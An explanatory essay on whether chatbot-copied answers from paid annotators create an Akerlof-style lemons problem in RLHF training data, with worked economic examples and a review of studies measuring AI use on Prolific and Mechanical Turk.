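# Does a lemons problem in paid human feedback corrupt alignment training data?

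## How paid human judgements become training data

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's answers. People called annotators choose the better of two answers, rate an answer on a scale, explain what is wrong with it, or show what a good one would have looked like. Many annotators are contractors who work through intermediary firms. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy these judgements in bulk to train chatbots to be helpful and avoid harm, and to test whether the training worked.

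The buyer pays on the assumption that a person did the judging. An annotator can now paste the task into a chatbot and sell the answer as their own, and the buyer often cannot tell. The standard economic account of such markets is George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model, named after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who cannot tell good items from bad pay only for average quality, so the sellers of good items leave. The market for human feedback may be going the same way, and the models trained on it may be worse as a result.

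### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The developer has the model produce two answers. Answer A asks which country the tenant lives in and suggests steps that make sense almost anywhere, such as requesting an itemised list of deductions. Answer B is longer and more confident, and it cites by name a statute that does not exist.

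An annotator reads both answers and picks one. Someone who spends ten minutes and looks up the statute will choose A, while someone who skims may well choose B. In both cases the developer receives the same kind of record, called a preference label, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice.

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down what people want from an answer as a formula for a computer to optimise. Another reason is that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators can often give finer judgements than "A" or "B". A common scale has five points, running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the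 mark to a win or loss before training on it, which discards most of that detail. The label is still useful when both answers are wrong, as long as one is less wrong than the other.

The labels go into the training of a second AI model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

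P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The exponential function turns each score into a positive weight, and the chance that a person prefers A is A's share of the total weight. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the weights are 7.39 and 2.72, and A's share is 7.39 out of 10.11, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

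Training uses this formula in reverse, to infer scores from known choices. A training program adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the reward model currently gives A a 73% probability of being chosen and the annotator picked A, the adjustment slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator picked B, the adjustment narrows the gap by a larger amount, because its size is proportional to the probability the model had given the losing answer, which is 0.27 when A is picked and 0.73 when B is picked. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that confirms them, whether or not the annotator was right. The formula also has no term for how the annotator reached the choice, so a choice made after ten minutes of checking counts the same as one made after a two-second glance.

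In the last step, the developer has the original model answer many new prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator needs to read these answers, since the reward model stands in for the annotators. If enough annotators liked the invented statute, the reward model will give high scores to confident legal citations, and the chatbot will learn to produce them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

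Real pipelines vary. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a stage between the annotators and the reward model in which developers combine several people's judgements of the same answers, for instance by majority vote. Some developers use a newer technique, direct preference optimisation, which leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, so the labels matter just as much.

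### The other things annotators sell

Besides comparisons, developers pay annotators to write example answers for a chatbot to imitate. Lambert notes that early chatbot training relied heavily on these answers, whereas the human work developers buy now includes more new prompts and more tasks that are hard for the best models.

Rubrics have become a large business. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, and a model can then use it to grade any number of answers. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a writer it calls Katya, who took a job writing rubrics for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She and hundreds of others wrote prompts that a user might send, then an ideal answer to each, then the criteria that made it ideal. One task took several hours. Other Mercor contractors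 do the grading themselves, using detailed rubrics to mark a model's attempts at small professional tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief (Fortune, 2026).

Some annotators write critiques. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to work on real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. The contractor therefore has to record some understanding of the prompt before judging the answers, but chatbots write this kind of summary well.

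Finally, developers buy judgements to test models as well as to train them. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists three uses of crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Unlike a bad label in training, a bad label in a test leaves the model unchanged but misleads the developer about it.

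### From the developer to the annotator

Large developers usually contract with a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their work, rather than hiring annotators individually. Annotators find tasks, submit work and collect their pay on a website called a platform, and many vendors run their own. Academic researchers, who buy in smaller amounts, often post their tasks directly on a crowdsourcing platform without using a vendor.

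According to Lambert, a developer buying labels first agrees with the vendor on written instructions, which are often long and full of corner cases. The vendor then delivers the labels in weekly batches. A fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Time is short because preference labels work best on answers from the developer's current models and become less useful when the answers come from an older model. Lambert also reports that vendors repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action, a problem separate from whether chatbots had produced the labels.

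In *The Verge*'s account, which the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) carried in translation as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a worker named Katya saw an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting at $45 an hour and upwards. The link led to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. Before starting, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Other workers further along the process reviewed her finished tasks. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and the managers later cancelled it.

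The buyer can see less with each link in the supply chain. It knows the vendor, the contract and the instructions, and it can reread any label in a batch and send work back. It can also set conditions for people it never meets, as Anthropic does when it writes standards for pay and worker wellness into its procurement contracts. But the vendor interviews the annotators, runs the monitoring software and employs the reviewers, so the buyer learns about the annotators' working habits only what the vendor finds out and chooses to pass on. The vendor has mixed motives for finding and reporting problems, because it cannot sell a batch it rejects.

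Annotators are paid either by the task or by the hour. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a freelance journalist in India says her earnings from labelling work for the vendor Invisible Technologies rose with the number of tasks she completed. A German journalist was paid by the hour at a start-up. Annotators paid by the task earn more per hour if they work faster. Hourly pay removes that reward for haste, but annotators may still be tempted to let a chatbot do the work and bill for the time.

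Advertised rates vary widely. The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put the median at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates across 49 platforms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for attorneys. An annotator whose project ends after two days earns much less than the advertised rate suggests.

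### Why a preference is hard to check

Older annotation work was mostly tasks such as marking which photographs contain a cat. A buyer can check that work cheaply by mixing in golden questions, which are photographs whose answers it already knows. An annotator who gets them wrong is careless or incompetent.

Most preference labels have no known correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Humans Help LLMs* that quality control is harder for these labels partly because annotators may legitimately prefer different things. In their simple model, a careful annotator chooses A over B with the same probability as the population at large, and a careless one picks either with equal probability.

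In this model, careless annotators are much harder for the buyer to detect when questions have no right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of the two answers in each comparison. A careful annotator then sides with the majority 60% of the time and a coin-tosser 50% of the time. The buyer needs about a hundred comparisons before that ten-point difference is twice the standard error, and it has to know the majority's preference on each one. With the cat photographs, five golden questions are enough to catch most coin-tossers, who get all five right only once in 32 attempts. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates of more than 20% in many preference datasets, so carelessness can easily pass for ordinary disagreement. An annotator who copies from a chatbot is even harder to catch this way, since the chatbot's choices are not random and may match the majority more often than an honest person's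 do.

How much of this disagreement counts as error depends on the annotators' role, which Coyne's analysis helps to clarify. If their job is to apply the developer's own standards to more cases than its staff can handle, the developer can check their answers against its own. If they are there to represent the public's views, or to exercise some authority on the public's behalf, disagreement is to be expected and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove quality. Most comparisons combine questions with checkable answers and questions on which disagreement is expected. In the deposit example, any reviewer with a search engine can establish that the statute was invented, but careful people will differ on whether a cautious or a brisk answer serves the tenant better.

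Liu and colleagues' second reason is that a buyer cannot trace the finished model's behaviour back to the annotator. Training mixes the labels of many people, and developers judge the result on dozens of measures, long after the annotators have moved on. If the chatbot uses too many legal citations, developers cannot tell from its behaviour which annotator skimmed answer B.

### Human labels in 2026

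Developers now have two substitutes for some of this work. They can use AI feedback, which consists of labels they openly obtain from an AI model. The best-known case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. They can also use automatically checkable rewards, where a program, instead of an annotator, tests whether code runs or whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution.

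According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a program can check, while reward models built on preferences apply to almost anything but need somebody's preferences to learn from. Rubrics are an attempt to get some of the reliability of the first and some of the range of the second. A checklist breaks quality into separate criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and the results are combined into a score. This approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). When annotators write the checklists, the human work happens earlier in the process, and one person's checklist may be used to grade many answers.

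How much of the training signal still comes from people is not public. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most model providers rely heavily on RLHF but notes that they disclose little. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), two of whose four authors work at Anthropic, says that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". Neither paper gives a number, and according to Lambert the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Spending on human judgements is easier to observe. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and developers would be unlikely to pay lawyers' rates for judgements they had no use for.

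Buyers of this work face two questions. The first is whether copied labels drive careful work out of the market, either because careful annotators leave (adverse selection) or because those who stay stop taking care (moral hazard). The second is whether the resulting data make models worse or make tests of them misleading. The answer to the first does not settle the second. Developers already choose to train on AI feedback, so a market full of copied labels might harm the buyer's budget more than the model. And even if most annotators remain careful, a small number of copied labels in a test meant to measure human opinion could give a developer the wrong result.

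## The lemons model, and what cheap AI adds to it

### Akerlof's used cars

Someone who has driven a car for a year knows things about it that a buyer cannot learn by inspecting it. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used a simple numerical example to show how this affects trade.

Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. If buyers have enough money, every car is sold when both sides can see the quality, and also when neither side can. In the second case, owners value any car at the average, which is 1, buyers value it at 1.5, and the two sides settle on a price in between.

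The market fails when only the owners know their cars' quality. All the cars look the same to buyers, so they all sell at one price, p. Owners sell only if their car's quality is below p, so the quality of the cars on offer runs evenly from 0 to p and averages p/2. The average car on offer is then worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so buyers don't buy.

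If every owner sold, the average car would be worth 1.5 to buyers. But at a price of 1.5, the owners of cars better than 1.5 keep them, which lowers the average quality on offer to 0.75, worth 1.125 to buyers. At a price of 1.125, the owners of cars between 1.125 and 1.5 drop out too, and the average remaining car is worth 0.84 to buyers. Each round cuts the price by another quarter, until only worthless cars are for sale. Buyers and sellers together lose a gain from trade that averages half a unit per car. Cheats take money from buyers, but Akerlof saw the major cost of dishonesty as the loss of honest sales that both sides wanted.

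Total collapse depends on the numbers, however. If quality ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, the average car would be worth 2.25 to buyers, which is more than the owner of the best car would ask, so every car would sell. Lichtig and Weksler (2023), in *Endogenous Lemon Markets*, point out that Akerlof's model is consistent with both full trade and collapse, so the model alone is not enough to predict which markets will fail. It also does not explain why some people own used cars and others want them. *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* adds a market for new cars and lets people choose between new and used. In that model the used market never shuts down, and a good deal of trade can survive even when sellers know far more than buyers.

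### The same arithmetic for labels

*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the Nobel prize Akerlof shared that year, uses a simpler version of the model with only two grades of quality. In this version, the market collapses when a good item is worth more to its seller than the average item is worth to buyers, because sellers of good items then leave.

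Here is the same condition applied to annotation, with invented figures. A careful label takes $1.00 worth of the annotator's time and is worth $1.50 to the buyer. A copied label costs the annotator $0.05 and is worth $0.20 to the buyer. If a share s of all labels is copied, the average label is worth

1.50 × (1 − s) + 0.20 × s = 1.50 − 1.30s

Competing buyers who know s bid the price up to this amount. The table gives the results in dollars per label.

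| Share copied | Price | Careful annotator's gain | Copier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.37 | 1.32 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 0.24 | 1.19 |
| 30% | 1.11 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| 40% | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0.15 |

Careful annotators break even when s is 0.50/1.30, or about 38%. Above that share, they lose money on every label and leave. Every label still on sale is then a copy, and the price drops to $0.20. Copiers still make $0.15 per label at that price.

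When copiers make up less than 38% of annotators, the careful annotators pay for the copying. If 100 annotators sell one label each and 20 of them are copiers, the price is $1.24. The 80 careful annotators each get $0.26 less than their label is worth, or $20.80 less in total. The 20 copiers each get $1.04 more than their label is worth, or $20.80 more in total. Buyers neither gain nor lose, because they pay the average value of a label.

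The 38% figure assumes that every careful annotator's time is worth the same. Suppose instead that 40 of the 80 could earn $1.25 elsewhere in the time a label takes, and the other 40 could earn $1.10. At a price of $1.24, the first group leaves. Copiers are now 20 of the remaining 60, so the price falls to $1.07 and the second group leaves. In this example, a copying rate of 20% is enough to drive out all the careful annotators, starting with those who have the best alternatives.

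### When any annotator can switch

An annotator can gain by secretly lowering the quality of each label, whereas the owner of a good car cannot save money by secretly making it worse just before the sale. The car sale is a case of adverse selection, in which the seller knows the quality of the item and the buyer does not. Economists call the annotator's case moral hazard, because one party takes an action that the other cannot see. Oregon State University's textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of a mechanic who tells a customer that a part is new when it is not.

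In the running example, switching to a chatbot saves the annotator $0.95 a label. Copiers and careful annotators receive the same price, so the gap between their earnings is $0.95 in every row of the table. The switch lowers the average quality of labels, but this barely affects the annotator who switches. In a market of 1,000 annotators, one more copier reduces the average value of a label by $1.30/1,000, or about an eighth of a cent. Akerlof noticed that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to the seller who provides it. If all 1,000 annotators switch, each earns $0.15 a label, instead of the $0.50 each would have earned if all had stayed careful.

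Some annotators will refuse to copy because they think it dishonest, like the work, or fear losing their account. The outcome depends on how many refuse. If 30 annotators in 100 are willing to copy, the price is $1.11 once they have all started, and the other 70 can carry on indefinitely. If 50 are willing, the price falls to $0.85, and the 50 who refuse can no longer cover their time. In that case, moral hazard turns half the annotators into copiers, and adverse selection then removes the other half. If all 100 are willing, careful work disappears without anyone leaving, so a buyer who watched only for departures would miss it.

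Liu and colleagues model preference annotation as a moral-hazard problem. A developer offers a contract, and the annotator chooses how much quality to supply, which the developer cannot observe directly. The model does not assume bad intentions, and the paper mentions exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels. Because the model covers only one annotator's effort under one contract, it omits the effect that matters most for a lemons problem, that one person's shortcut lowers the price offered to another.

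In Lichtig and Weksler's model, a seller secretly chooses what kind of item to produce before the sale, and this choice and the market price affect each other. In the simplest example, the seller chooses between an item that is certainly worth 1 to the seller and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. Buyers value any item at 0.5 more than the seller does. If sellers chose the safe item, every item would sell at 1.5. But at that price, a seller does better by taking the gamble, selling the item if it is worth 0 and keeping it if it is worth 2, which yields 1.75 on average. Buyers expect this, which creates a lemons market where the price drops to 0.5 and only the items worth 0 to the seller are sold.

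The parallel with annotation is only partial. Those sellers produce bad items by taking risks, which costs them nothing, whereas an annotator copies to save effort and has no use for an unsold label. Lichtig and Weksler also note that earlier work, using different set-ups, found that adding hidden actions to hidden information does not necessarily make matters worse. In both cases, though, nobody has to begin with a stock of bad items, because the market price may lead sellers who can choose quality in secret to produce them.

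### What is new about AI

Annotators could cheat long before chatbots, since clicking A or B at random takes two seconds. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that the flaws in paid data collection are old and that language models have amplified them. They say that platforms that rely on pay and tight control reduce people's interest in the work itself, and annotators come to care about getting through tasks efficiently. If they are right, the platforms are partly responsible for how many people refuse to copy.

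Chatbots worsen the lemons problem most for written work. Random clicking never produced a usable critique or rubric, but a chatbot can now write in seconds a rubric that used to take several hours. For preference labels, copying a chatbot's choices saves little time over random clicking, but the worker is less likely to be caught because those choices are not random.

A copied label is also usually better than a random one, which helps the buyer. If the bad labels in the running example were worth nothing, careful annotators would leave once a third of labels were bad, rather than when 38% were. AI may therefore make each bad label less harmful but greatly increase their number.

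A copier also chooses which chatbot to use, a hidden choice that random clicking never involved, and the best chatbots may cost more. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a similar choice, made by an AI agent that is delegated a task and selects both the model and the amount of computation to use. The agent's pay rises with the quality of the result, and above a certain rate of reward the agent earns more by switching to another model. An annotator on a flat rate gets no extra pay for a better answer, so a copier has an incentive to use the cheapest chatbot that will escape notice. The $0.20 value of a copied label therefore depends on which chatbots copiers choose, and may be well below the value of a label from the best available model.

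### When copying creates a lemons problem

A lemons problem requires that the buyer cannot tell copied labels from careful ones at a cost worth paying. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that checking is worthwhile when its reliability, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the difference in value between good and bad work, exceeds its cost. If that difference is $1.30 a label, a check with a reliability of 0.5 is worth at most $0.65 a label.

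Cao applies the rule to several professions. Lawyers still check AI-written briefs for invented citations, because courts have punished those who did not. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, could easily have checked citations too, but a report on its 2026 submissions found invented ones in at least 50 of the 300 papers it examined, each already reviewed by three to five people. These examples are good evidence that checking lapses when the effort outweighs the benefit to the checker. They are much weaker evidence for the next step in the lemons model, since they do not show careful authors giving up.

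The price drives careful annotators away only if a copied label is also worth sufficiently less than a careful one. If the value of a copied label rises from $0.20 to $0.60, careful annotators stay until 56% of labels are copied. At $0.90, they stay until 83%. At $1.00 or above, the average label is always worth at least what a careful one costs to make, so the price never drives careful annotators away, although they can still gain by switching to copying.

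Finally, the market must have no other way to separate good sellers from bad. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as arrangements that do this in ordinary markets. A brand name helps because a disappointed customer can stop buying. He also described merchants, who make a living by recognising quality and vouching for it. Annotation vendors could do the same. In the running example, a vendor that could reliably pick out careful annotators would have a margin of up to $0.50 a label, the difference between what a careful label costs and what the buyer would pay for it.

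Most of these arrangements depend on the buyer eventually discovering poor quality. A car with a bad gearbox breaks down, and the owner claims on the guarantee or warns the neighbours. But nobody can trace a finished model's faults back to a copied label. Repeated dealing doesn't solve this, because a buyer can work with an annotator for a year and learn very little if the labels remain just as hard to judge. Credentials are less affected, since a buyer can verify a law degree before work starts, but an annotator whose degree shows they can do careful work may still not do it.

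### When the copy is just as good

If the copied label is worth the full $1.50, copying does not make the data worse. The buyer pays $1.50 for a label it could have gotten from the same chatbot for $0.05, and the annotator keeps the difference. This deceives the buyer and wastes its money, but it is no longer a lemons problem, because the buyer is not getting a worse label.

Openly using AI becomes the better deal long before the copy reaches that standard. A careful label in the example creates $0.50 of value beyond its cost. A copied label creates more than that once it is worth over $0.55. At a value of $0.80, a buyer who openly obtained AI feedback would gain $0.75 on each label, though each label would be much worse than a careful one. Developers who already train on AI feedback have presumably made a similar calculation. Cao accepts that replacing costly human work may be efficient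 where the quality matches, but doubts that this applies to training data, because its flaws carry over into later models.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar conclusion about value by a different argument. In their model, early-career workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and firms cannot tell the difference. If the work is useful only as proof of ability, like a student's problem set, no worker gains from the AI and most lose, at least in the outcome the paper concentrates on, where firms can still infer each worker's ability. If the work itself is valuable and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains. A training label is useful in itself, so it belongs with the second kind of work, though an annotator's entry test is closer to the problem set.

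Their model also gives some reason to doubt that undetectable AI output must ruin a market. When less able workers top up their output with AI, the most able can still stand out by submitting more, and unless AI is very cheap they work harder than before. An annotator choosing between A and B can't stand out this way, because one "A" looks the same as any other. Someone writing a critique or a rubric has more room to show skill, so careful people may stay in that work longer.

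Whether a copied label is as good as a careful annotator's also depends on what else the buyer has. If two annotators paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, their agreement may give the buyer only one opinion, where two careful annotators who agreed would have given it two. If the buyer already collects AI feedback from that chatbot, the copied label may add nothing, however sensible it is. And a buyer who wants to know what people think doesn't get what it paid for, even if the chatbot's answer is better.

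### What the model predicts

As buyers learn about copying, they should offer less. Careful annotators should then leave, starting with those who have the best alternatives. Pay should fall towards the value of a copied label, and some buyers should leave the market and either have their own staff make the labels or do without human labels.

That last step should come sooner for labels than for cars, because a buyer of labels can get AI feedback directly, for a few cents, by asking a chatbot which answer is better. In the example, AI feedback costs $0.05 and is worth $0.20, which leaves the buyer $0.15 ahead. The buyer will pay an annotator only if that leaves it at least as well off, so the highest price it will offer falls by $0.15, to 1.35 − 1.30s. The share of copied labels at which careful annotators leave then falls from 38% to 27%. Once they have gone, the buyer has no reason to pay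 an annotator $0.20 for a copy of feedback it can get for $0.05, so the paid market ends.

All of this depends on what buyers believe. If 30% of labels are copied but buyers assume that none are, they keep paying $1.50 for labels worth $1.11 on average. Careful annotators stay and pay remains stable, but the training data are still contaminated. If only 10% of labels are copied but buyers suspect 40%, they offer $0.98. Unless a better-informed buyer outbids them, careful annotators then leave and the suspicion comes true. Trends in pay therefore don't prove how common copying is.

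Falling pay has other possible causes. If AI feedback improves, developers may need fewer annotators even if every annotator is careful. A better test would be whether pay falls most where buyers find work hardest to check, and whether careful annotators leave at a higher rate than careless ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences described many results of similar tests in other markets as ambiguous, partly because researchers struggle to tell adverse selection from moral hazard. One study it cites, of used pickup trucks, found no support for the lemons prediction in a market very like Akerlof's own example.

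Remedies also make the theory harder to test. The textbook chapter *Market for Lemons* treats spending on inspections and warranties as evidence of a lemons problem, even in markets that work tolerably well. By that reasoning, a healthy annotation market with expensive monitoring would support the theory, and so would a collapsed market with no monitoring. The theory is easier to test when buyers' checks suddenly become less effective, as they did when chatbots arrived, because researchers can compare pay, departures and quality before and after the change.

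## How often paid annotators use AI

Published estimates of AI use among paid online workers range from 1% to 84%. In the running example, careful annotators leave once 38% of labels are copies, so real markets could be on either side of that point. The estimates differ mainly because researchers studied different platforms and tasks and counted different things. None of them gives a separate figure for the preference labels that developers buy.

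The measurements of AI use come from crowdsourcing platforms, mostly Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs. Much of the work on these platforms is answering surveys, but some is annotation. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 58% of those who used crowdsourcing had used it to evaluate model outputs, and 38% had used it to train machine-learning models.

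Some estimates give the share of workers who have used AI, and others give the share of finished work that contains AI output. If half of all annotators copy one label in fifty from an AI, only 1% of labels are copies. The price in the lemons model depends on the share of labels that are copied.

### Medical summaries in 2023

The early estimates come from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, in which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. An earlier study had set the same task before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers had summaries certain to be written by people. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a classifier, a small AI model, to tell the two kinds apart. It correctly classified 99% of test summaries. They then ran it on the workers' 46 summaries, from June 2023.

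The researchers' estimate of 33–46% is a range because they applied two cut-offs to a classifier's probability that a summary was AI-written. That probability was above 50% for 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 of them (33%). The range doesn't account for sampling error, which is large with so few summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 31% to 61%. The researchers also logged keystrokes. Workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human at the 98% cut-off.

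A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific and estimated AI use in three ways. One was to count every summary that a classifier rated more than 50% likely to be AI-written, which gave 33.3%. Another was to average the classifier's probabilities, after an adjustment meant to match them to how often it was right, which gave 35.2%.

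The third method corrects the simple count for the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a share a of human summaries and misses a share b of AI summaries, then

true share = (flagged share − a) / (1 − a − b)

With invented error rates of 1% and 5%, a flagged share of 33.3% becomes 32.3/94, or 34.4%. The researchers' estimated error rates gave 35.4%.

The three results agree closely, but this is weak confirmation because they all rely on the same classifier's output. The keystroke records, which show whether a worker copied text, offer a better check because the classifier did not use them. The classifier labelled 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker had not. GPTZero, a commercial detector, put the overall share at 28.5%. If the 9% were all false positives, and the false positive rate was the same among workers who copied text,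 the same formula would lower the estimate to about 27%.

In a follow-up experiment, which mainly tested ways of discouraging AI use, estimates of that use varied widely with the method of measurement. Among workers under no restrictions, the classifier estimated AI use at 28%, while 16% admitted it. Only 11% left near-certain traces, such as ChatGPT's formatting in pasted text or a finishing time too short for reading and typing. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers who left such traces admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that admitting it would not affect their pay.

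Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for chatbots, so AI use is probably lower in most other paid tasks. Their rates are also more than three years old. Chatbots have become much better and more popular since then, so AI use for summarising could now be higher.

### Pasted answers in 2025

Later studies focused more on how participants entered text than on how it read. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. They flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed what they submitted. About 9% of participants submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source, despite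 measures to deter this. Some may have had help from another person, since they were more than twice as likely as other participants to share a location with someone else in the study.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on Mechanical Turk.

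*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy and paste to look up a word or to move their own sentences around, so a single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, and 45% is an upper limit on the share of participants who used AI this way.

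The stricter tests wrongly flag people who draft their answers in another program, and they miss people who show a chatbot a screenshot and paste only one or two of its replies. They also miss anyone who retypes the chatbot's answer, though Xu and Malkin think few people would do this, since retyping saves no time.

The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect organised fraud. About 41% of participants there connected from closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did, so some of the 49 accounts may have belonged to the same few people. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026), so the highest rates describe a platform that no longer exists.

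Asking people directly produces lower figures on Prolific. All five Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged, four in the short survey and one in a longer version, denied using AI. But in an earlier survey they cite, 34% of participants said they had used it. Some researchers who buy crowd work also use AI when answering surveys. Nine of the 155 who responded to the survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* admitted using it to fill in parts of the questionnaire.

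### Chat histories matched to finished work

The largest measurement relies on workers' ChatGPT histories rather than on writing style, pasting or confessions. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected timestamped ChatGPT histories from 408 Prolific workers, along with timestamped records of the Prolific studies they had completed. If a worker had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing a study, an AI model read the exchange and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what the study asked for.

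The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers messaged ChatGPT during 12,564 of them, often about something else. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 7,100, or 1.0% of the total. This count includes small contributions and submissions to studies that allowed AI, and 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

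Although 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of all assisted submissions. Without them, only 0.4% of submissions would have been assisted. The share of assisted work a buyer receives therefore depends heavily on whether it hires one of these people, and in a small project that share could easily be zero or 20%.

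The 1% figure may be too low because it covers only ChatGPT, and about three-quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Heavy copiers may also have been reluctant to take part. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 completed the original study and donated their chat histories, and 425 of those later supplied their Prolific records. Those who declined the later request had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but the most cautious copiers may have dropped out before donating anything.

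The figure may also be too high, because every worker in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, while only about 63% of the Prolific workers the researchers surveyed did. Sehgal and colleagues say they cannot tell which error is larger. But even if workers got three times as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, the total for Prolific as a whole would be only about 4%.

In July 2026 the same researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those they asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. The others received lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Only some lists included the statement about using AI, so the difference in average count between the two groups gives the share who had used it, without identifying anyone. This method gave 14%, too close to 11% for the researchers to conclude that anonymity had made people more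 honest.

Both survey figures look far too low. If the 63% who use ChatGPT weekly resemble the workers who donated their histories, then at least 43% of Prolific workers have used it on a study. Embarrassment may explain part of the gap, but so may forgetting, which anonymity doesn't prevent. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and someone who asked ChatGPT for help with two or three of them may not remember.

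The 1% from chat histories is compatible with the 8–9% from keystrokes. The keystroke studies counted people in particular surveys with written answers, while Sehgal and colleagues counted submissions across more than 127,000 studies of every kind. Workers are even more tempted to use AI when summarising a medical abstract. The most relevant estimate for a buyer is the one from the task most like the buyer's own.

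### Automated respondents

A worker can also hand over the whole job to an AI agent, a program that opens the web page, reads the questions and fills in the answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that the debate about AI in surveys confuses this with getting help on particular answers. They also distinguish between an agent that completes one survey when a person gives it the link and one that maintains a convincing account on a platform by itself, which is much harder. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.

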